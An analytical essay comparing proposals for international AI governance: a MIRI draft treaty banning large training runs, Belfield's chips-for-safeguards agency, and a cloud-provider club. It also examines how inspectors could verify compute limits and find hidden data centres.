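Scher, Abecassis, Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so the treaty limits compute instead.

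The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would act only when both agreed. Other countries could join the treaty and perhaps later the council. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining as a state, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

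| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports its code, data and planned compute; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

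The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. A developer with 15 trillion tokens of text could train a model of at most 11 billion weights, compared with 70 billion in the earlier example. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, used about three times the permitted compute in training. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they expect better algorithms to make models trained with this much compute more capable before any treaty takes effect. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025.

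To enforce these limits, each state would have to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have 120 days to move the chips into monitored facilities and register their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work.

The figure of 16 comes from how long a small cluster would need to break the rules. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. If sixteen of them achieve half that speed in practice, they perform

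16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and reach the two limits after

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore pass the monitoring limit in a week, but would find a banned run impractically slow. Larger clusters are more urgent, and the timetable for registering them follows the same arithmetic:

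| Cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

States would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could finish a banned training run. But the timetable gives states until the second year to find the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. The limit on further training is also easier to break than the main training limit. Sixteen H100s, a cluster too small to require registration, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, which is enough to substantially modify an existing model.

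A limit on compute would become less effective as algorithms improved, so the treaty also bans research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview and whose employment governments could track. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is unavoidable in this case.

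The treaty would presume approval for AI chip sales between members and refusal for sales to outsiders. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. Penalties would range from closer monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities, including those of states that never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate, so the treaty would legalise the sabotage on which Hendrycks and colleagues base deterrence. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

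The council's voting rule makes enforcement weakest against its own two members. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared facilities, but a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site would need the council's consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the draft, a government that could not get an inspection would have to rely on its own spies, sanctions or force.

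Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and outline gradual steps towards one. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Their governments would then exchange confidential lists of data centres each year and announce large training runs in advance, with limits coming later. The plan also includes a secure line between officials, which the incident channel of September 2026 resembles, but neither government has agreed to exchange the lists.

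### Chips in return for safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) to let frontier training continue under supervision. The proposal adapts two institutions from nuclear governance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets rules for civilian nuclear sites, inspects them and helps countries use nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material.

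Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would do for frontier AI what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It would set common standards for assessing large training runs before they begin, protecting models from theft and testing them independently. It would also check that governments enforced those standards, and help countries obtain AI for public purposes. The rules would cover only the largest runs, from about 10²⁶ FLOP when Belfield wrote, and the threshold would rise over time. Scher and colleagues would ban runs far smaller than this, starting at a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

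A Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield also calls a Secure Compute Agreement, would pressure countries to comply. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that fell short could regain access by improving its rules. The agreement would not affect phones, laptops or most other computers, since the chips it covers make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

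Belfield gives several reasons why outsiders might join. The best chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stockpile them and then ignore the agreement. A government that regulates its own AI companies would not want competitors to move to an unregulated "compute haven", as firms move to tax havens. Once the main producers had joined, anyone who wanted their chips would have to accept their terms.

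The first step would be a register of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Each chip would then get a unique identity and a record of who was responsible for it, with random audits. Countries would begin withholding chips from non-members only in the last phase. Meanwhile, national AI safety institutes would develop shared tests that could become the agency's standards.

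American policy since then has shown how hard it is to keep conditions on chip access focused on safety. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made access depend partly on security, but it favoured allies, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. That month the Trump administration also backed a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield had named as a country that might resent a certification requirement. A buyer that can get chips through a direct deal with Washington has little reason to submit to an agency's inspections.

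### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison between chips and nuclear technology is strongest on supply. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both hard to make. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have between one and three. By this measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

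The comparison with nuclear material is weaker when it comes to defining a dangerous amount. The IAEA plans its inspections around quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, and that number stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. A compute threshold is less stable because better algorithms keep reducing the FLOP needed for a given capability. Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements would undermine his plan. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues tries to stop such improvements, which no nuclear treaty had to do.

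Nuclear inspectors can also distinguish power station fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment. AI chips have no comparable property that shows their intended use, so selling them to a certified country gives it much of what it would need for a dangerous project. India showed the risk in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

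The NPT's record offers some support to both designs. It has 191 parties, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Belfield can treat this record as a good result, because an agreement that made most frontier AI safer would still be worth having. Scher and colleagues think one unsupervised superintelligence would be as bad as a large nuclear war, so a treaty as successful as the NPT would fail by their standard. Their proposed treaty therefore allows attacks on countries that have not signed.

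Both nuclear institutions also took time to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957 with rules for research reactors and small power reactors, and settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. Belfield finds this encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can grow, but it is less encouraging to anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years.

### A club of states and cloud providers

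Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, so the company that owns the data centre can see how much compute each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making these companies intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks are in the fight against money laundering. The cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, check whether those customers followed the rules, and cut off those who did not.

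Cloud providers already hold much of the information they would need to monitor large training runs. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate the maximum size of any run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs tens of thousands of H100s for about three months, so each provider would have few customers to monitor. The same duties would have to apply to developers that own their data centres, since they could otherwise avoid monitoring by using their own chips.

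Without common standards, a developer could avoid a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by splitting a run between two compute providers so that neither half reaches it. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, since each half would still use compute as fast as a frontier project. Providers under different governments could recognise the split only if both kept such records and their governments shared them. Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because developers will otherwise go where oversight is weakest.

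Their worked example is American law, but it could be the basis for a club of countries. Member governments would impose the same duties on their cloud companies and let customers anywhere in the club use any company that met them. Companies outside the club would lose those customers and might lose access to new chips. Belfield describes a similar 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting individual data centres. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 and which publicly lists countries with poor controls on money laundering.

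The United States has dropped some of the rules that such an agreement could build on. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 6,000 times the size at which Scher and colleagues would require registration. It also directed cloud companies to report large foreign training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires data centres to identify large Chinese customers, but its purpose is to keep those customers out, and it doesn't cover how safely American or European developers train their models.

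### Who would have to join

| | Ban above a threshold | Chips in return for safeguards | Cloud club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required members | United States and China, then nearly everyone | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | United States and other states with large cloud companies |
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some research | Sales of advanced chips to countries without certified rules | Large-scale use of chips by customers who break the rules |
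| Inducement to join | Freedom from a rival's superintelligence; access to chips | Access to chips; shared benefits | Access to customers and cloud services |
| Enforcement | Inspection, sanctions and finally force | Loss of new chips | Loss of service, then exclusion from the club |
| First step | American-Chinese declaration and exchange of information | Register of advanced chips | Common duty to identify large customers |

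The ban could not start without both the United States and China. The United States has the leading developers and most of the chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if it stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each government could prepare by counting its own chips, but neither would limit AI training unless the other did too.

Belfield expects the agency he proposes to begin without China, because of hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since China joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. But China was a minor nuclear power in 1968, and the two leading ones, the United States and the Soviet Union, had written the treaty together. An AI agreement without China would be more like a nuclear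 treaty without the Soviet Union, because China is one of the two leading powers in AI.

China could later join Belfield's scheme and regain access to chips, which he presents as an improvement on export controls that only cut it off. This offer was more attractive to China in 2024 than it is now. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 without demanding inspections, Beijing restricted purchases. It is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for such chips, although it might do so for better chips or lithography machines.

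A chip agreement without the United States is hard to imagine. Belfield considers whether America's allies could run their own frontier project with Dutch machines, East Asian factories, and British and Canadian researchers. He doubts it, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection. That dependence would also stop them from withholding chips from the United States. The standard-setting half of his plan could go ahead without the United States, but his proposed agency would then have no chips to offer.

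The cloud club could start without China and even, on a small scale, without the United States. The European Union could demand records from any cloud company that operates data centres in its territory, including American companies, but those records would not cover most frontier training, which takes place in the United States. A club without China would also miss Chinese developers who use Chinese clouds, and more of them will probably switch to those clouds after the November rule.

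Agreements that are easier to start do less about the rivalry between the United States and China. An agreement without China would begin among the countries that already restrict its access to chips, and Beijing would have reason to treat it as an attempt at containment. The ban would avoid this by giving China an equal vote, but both governments would first have to accept the most demanding terms.

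### Concentrated power and unequal benefits

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give a few governments great power over everyone else. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and the changes would bind every other member. The treaty's council is supposed to review any attack a member carries out in the treaty's name, but it acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Officials in each country would also gain new powers to monitor data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse.

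Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, one to ten people might end up with unrivalled power and little public oversight. They propose narrowing the officials' authority, making it more transparent and putting it under several governments. Their comparison is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would be accepting a permanent inspectorate and a right to bomb data centres to guard against something that may never exist.

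The ban would also preserve existing advantages. The United States would lose its lead in training new models, as Scher and colleagues concede, but it would keep its much larger stock of chips for running existing ones. The prohibition on research into better chips would halt China's effort to catch up in manufacturing. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking China's access to lithography machines. China would have to accept dependence on foreign technology under a treaty of unlimited duration, the sort of term Fearon expects states to hold out against.

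Belfield anticipates the complaint that his agreement would divide the world as the NPT did, into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. He answers that American controls already affect the whole market, and that his scheme would at least set out how excluded countries could gain access. It would also apply one standard to everyone, whereas the NPT bars its members from having the bomb unless they had exploded one before 1967. In practice the chip producers would decide what counted as compliance, and withholding chips would hardly work as a penalty against the producers themselves.

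He also proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies pool their largest training runs in a joint project, which he considers more legitimate than leaving them to one company or one country. But he expects the American government to make the final decisions and its partners to be content with being consulted. The allies would contribute in return for influence, and their main protection would be the right to leave.

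A cloud club could entrench the large American providers, which can afford compliance departments more easily than a new competitor can. Heim and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because the duties would apply only to companies able to host very large AI projects. Foreign governments also worry that the US government might obtain records of their ministries' computing. Heim and colleagues suggest that the industry develop privacy standards, and acknowledge that more research is needed on how to win broad international support.

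Poorer countries have few clusters large enough to fall under Belfield's rules. These countries could lose more under the ban, since a university with 24 H100s would have to register them and perhaps move them to a distant monitored site. Scher and colleagues reply that the university could still use its chips remotely, and that existing models and most specialised research in fields such as medicine would remain available. Belfield would make wider access part of the agency's purpose. He points to French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries.

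Governments in poorer countries will remember that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made similar promises. It recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. A poorer state would therefore have good reason to ask for any promised chips or money when it signs.

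## Verifying limits on chips and their use

A government that limits its own compute will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the inspection and enforcement measures in eight proposals, divide this verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that chips in monitored facilities are used only for permitted work, bring every new chip into such a facility, and find chips that a state has hidden from them.

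An agreement needs all three checks, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest. Suppose inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching forbidden work at a declared site, a 90 per cent chance of noticing diverted chips, and a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret site. A careful cheat would face a 20 per cent chance of detection, however good the other checks were. For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend judging any scheme by its weakest part.

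### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

The operator of a monitored data centre would first declare which model it was training or running, with what code and data, and on which chips. Inspectors would then compare the declaration with evidence that is hard to fake.

The simplest evidence is physical. Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with a register, and install sealed cameras that show whether anyone has removed or altered one. A power meter helps show how hard the chips are working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If an operator declared a job that needed only 60,000 of them and the meter still showed 130 megawatts, inspectors would ask how the other 40,000 were being used.

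Power readings are an imprecise measure of computation because the draw also depends on the kind of calculation and how well engineers have tuned it. With an error of 5 per cent, 5,000 of those 100,000 chips could do undeclared work unnoticed. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, these 5,000 chips would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours.

Network measurements reveal more. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The procedure has four steps:

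1. The device computes a "hash" of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, and from which nobody can reconstruct the data.
2. Inspectors receive the hashes and record the time. The operator watches the same line, to be sure that nothing else is leaving, and stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check them against the hashes and repeat the declared work.
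4. The inspectors learn whether the declaration was accurate but never see the data.

Random checks work well even at a very busy site. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If one in a hundred is false, about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance. The total number of records makes no difference, so inspectors would not need more checks at a larger data centre.

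This device is meant to keep the results of a forbidden job from leaving the building unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. It can work only if guards and inspectors make sure there is no other route out. Nobody has built one yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

Repeating declared work to check it raises separate problems. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors could rerun the training between two successive copies and see whether it produced the second. Rerunning 1 per cent of a 10²⁴-FLOP run would take 16 H100s about a week. But AI chips don't always produce the same results from the same instructions, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator might construct records that fall within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues think further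 tests could expose such records, but researchers have not finished developing them. The reruns would also need a "trusted cluster" of chips that inspectors supplied and guarded, while the operator controlled what information left it.

On-chip mechanisms would produce the evidence inside the AI chip. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every model and data set the chip processed. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secrets and see only the result. For example, one government could run its safety tests on another's model without either government revealing its tests or model to the other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the technique in a pilot with Anthropic. A more ambitious proposal is a chip that stops working unless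 it regularly receives a new licence.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chip security features would withstand a determined state. Lone researchers with little money have broken those of leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A manufacturer usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Beijing would also have to rely on records from American-designed chips, and Washington on records from Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device so that neither side needs to trust the other's processors, after a survey of methods for checking hardware found none sufficient alone against a highly capable opponent.

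Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this first task to be solvable, because if every other check left doubt, the operator could cut the power and inspectors could confirm that the chips were off. The reasoning is technically sound, but it would be unlikely to persuade governments in a negotiation. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres would be agreeing that it might have to switch them off if the measurements were inconclusive.

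### Six layers of evidence

No single verification method is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers. Each layer groups similar methods that could in principle cover all three tasks without the other layers. If one layer fails, another may still expose a violation.

| Layer | Evidence | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Commercial versions exist but are probably breakable; complete records are only proposed | Flaws are hard to repair; rivals distrust each other's suppliers |
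| Network taps | Samples or hashes of data moving between chips or out of the site | Designs only | The most thorough taps need redesigned network equipment |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | Total work done, compared with the work declared | Meters exist; the analysis is unfinished | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by staff | Could begin soon; other industries have them | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
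| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could begin soon; nuclear inspectors use them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts provide | In use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The closest things to prototypes are the British pilot and an open-source tool that produces a limited form of signed record.

Extra layers of verification help if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, would together have an 87.5 per cent chance. If all three always failed together, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. This is the best argument for including layers that depend on people, since a flaw in a chip would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation.

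A large project also has many people who might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A government running a secret programme would choose a small group and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also expect projects to need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The 1 per cent figure is also high for a state that treats talking to foreign inspectors as treason.

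### Following new chips from the factory

The second task looks the most manageable, because few companies make advanced chips. The foundry would give each chip a unique identifier. Inspectors would follow the chip through testing, packaging and assembly into a server, and confirm that it arrived at a monitored facility. They would later visit a random sample of chips to check that nobody had moved them. Members would close any chip factory that inspectors could not track.

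Extending the agreement to smaller groups of chips would not make tracking much harder, since inspectors follow each chip regardless of cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking to remain feasible for years. If it failed completely, governments could halt chip production at a handful of plants.

Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of the problem. TSMC's records don't cover chips made by SMIC, so Beijing would have to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC's factories. Washington has spent four years trying to hold those factories back, and the inspectors would see how well they were doing.

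If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year, each year of delay in tracking chips multiplies the untracked stock by 2.5. Once tracking begins, the chips already sold will make up 40 per cent of all the computing power ever sold after one year, 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three. A register that ignored every existing chip would therefore still cover most of the world's AI compute fairly soon. But Barnett points out that the absolute size of the untracked stock matters more than its share. A few thousand untracked chips can train a forbidden model, no matter how many millions inspectors monitor.

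### Finding hidden capacity

The third task begins with paperwork. Sales records, company accounts and building permits can show who bought chips even if they don't show where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten report the results of the most thorough public attempt, by Epoch AI:

| AI chips | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a particular owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
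| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

(Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, so these are probably amounts of computing power and not numbers of physical chips.)

Most of the 3.36 million chips are unlikely to be secret. Epoch AI thinks the most important owners in this group are the dozens of smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Others belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies mostly own these projects, even when governments support them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unexplained after a more determined search, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

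It is much easier to learn who owns the chips than where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located facilities that house only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. TechSpot reports 15 per cent as the share that Epoch AI had not found by November 2025, but Koopmanschap and Barten's reading is more plausible because Epoch AI set out to catalogue only large and visible sites. An intelligence agency, or an inspectorate that could demand addresses from the five American companies that own most of the chips, would locate far more than a small research institute looking for the biggest buildings.

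Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows what analysts can learn about a site once they have found it. Using satellite images, regulatory filings and the visible cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. According to TechSpot, the cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. At this site, that would be an error of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. Epoch AI also labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user speculative, and acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may leave it "in the dark about who uses it" (404 Media).

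Satellites detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, and small data centres can use ordinary equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat. It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such large cooling equipment on a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and the cooling for a site with 100 looks like ordinary air conditioning.

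The evidence for 10 megawatts as the detection limit is weak. It comes from one open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish how small a data centre a better-equipped agency could find.

Electricity records can also narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about that much power. This method also requires utilities to hand over their records, and utilities in a hostile state would not do so.

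Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be in place within a year. They work at sites of any size, though a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but can't rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a state is trying to hide one.

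### What a hidden site could train

Whether that is good enough depends on how strict the agreement is. The eight proposals include bans on training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At the draft treaty's assumed efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the strictest of these limits in about 28 hours, but the looser ones would take it much longer:

| Hidden site, in H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
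|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 320 years |

Satellites would be almost useless as a safeguard against secret training under the draft treaty. The treaty requires states to register clusters above 16 H100s, but the smallest site that satellites can reliably find is more than 600 times larger. A state could train a banned model every few weeks at a site well below that size. A training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to police. A site too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to exceed that limit, though a well-hidden site with 100,000 chips would need only four months.

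That advantage would not last. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under a third of the looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. But algorithms keep improving, so the same result takes less compute over time. The slowest rate that Barnett cites is a threefold gain each year. At that rate, after about thirteen months of progress, a hidden site of this size could achieve in a year of training what required 10²⁷ FLOP when the limit was set. At the fastest rate, three or four months of progress would be enough. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find smaller sites.

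Distributed training has a similar effect. If developers learn to train one model across many locations, ten sites of 1,000 chips each can do the work of one site of 10,000, minus what they lose to slower connections, and each site looks like an ordinary building. Barnett writes that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, requiring smaller clusters to register, or asking internet providers to watch for the heavy traffic that such training produces. Each measure would mean more surveillance of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a capable state might evade the traffic monitoring.

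Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks. Inspectors can watch known chips as closely as they like and follow new ones from the factory gate, but the smaller an unknown site is, the fewer traces it leaves for them to find. Most of the measures in the eight proposals concern chips that inspectors have already found.

If states tracked all new chips, hidden capacity could come only from chips made before the agreement. Those chips would wear out and become outdated, and their owners could not replace them. Hidden chips would therefore do the most damage in the first few years, unless algorithms improved faster than the chips wore out. This is another reason to start tracking production early, even without a limit on training.

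### What rivals have let inspectors see

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, is the best evidence that hostile powers will accept intrusive inspections. It let each side inspect the other's missile and bomber bases at short notice and keep monitors permanently at the gates of certain missile factories. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

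Both sides limited what the inspectors could learn. Under New START, a visiting team chose a missile and counted its warheads while covers hid their design. Baker and colleagues note that escorts accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits, and that the two governments told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this information could have helped an enemy choose targets. Sharing a list of data centres would be less dangerous.

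START is a good precedent for counting chips, which, like missiles, are physical objects at declared places. It is a weaker precedent for checking what chips compute, because missile inspectors could do their job without learning the secrets inside a warhead. The hashes proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would serve the same purpose as the covers on the warheads, but the covers were much simpler and both sides could see that they worked. States may also keep AI chips at military sites and refuse to open them to inspectors, as Barnett fears. START is encouraging here, because its inspectors visited some of the most sensitive bases in both countries.

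The timing of the inspections suggests that they depended on political relations as well as workable methods. The Soviet Union had resisted them for decades and accepted them in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race. By then satellites had been checking earlier missile limits for fifteen years. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Inspectors still knew how to count warheads, but the political relationship that inspections required had broken down.

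China has never opened its nuclear forces to American inspectors, so START offers little guidance on what Beijing would accept. But China does admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including to commercial chemical plants. This is some evidence that it objects less to inspection itself than to inspection by a rival with a larger arsenal.

### Weak verification or weak demand for it

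Poor verification is a serious obstacle to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that signed one today could not be confident of finding a secret site that could break it in a day. This causes suspicion. When an interviewer asked the American vice-president, JD Vance, in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. Cankaya and colleagues quote his answer as a reason to develop better checks. A reliable way to tell whether China had stopped would remove one reason to continue.

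The difficulty of verification is a poor explanation for the lack of any agreement at all. The United States and China could exchange lists of their largest data centres, which each could confirm by satellite without site visits. They could admit inspectors to count chips at a few declared sites, or agree on a loose training limit that they could check reasonably well with present methods for a year or two. None of these steps requires tamper-proof chips or a new kind of network device. Neither government has publicly proposed any of them.

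Known funding for this research is also small. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the research problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The exceptions they mention are grants of 4.1 million dollars in 2024 and an expected 2 to 10 million announced in 2025, for research on hardware that could support verification. At 30,000 dollars a chip, the two together would buy about 200 to 470 H100s. Governments may also be paying for classified work. But mutual verification is of little use if one side keeps the method secret from the other, so at least part of a serious effort would have to be public or shared with the rival.

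Political unwillingness therefore explains more of the present delay than technical weakness does, and it helps to keep the technology weak. But if both governments decided now that they wanted a strict limit, the lack of verification would delay them, because the chip features can be broken, the network devices have not been built, and the smaller sites cannot be seen from above.

The United States and the Soviet Union once dealt with a similar problem by working on it together. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from abroad. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. An equivalent for AI would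 be a joint trial at one American and one Chinese data centre, using chips that neither side considered sensitive. The trial would cost little and impose no limits, but there is no public sign that either government has suggested one.
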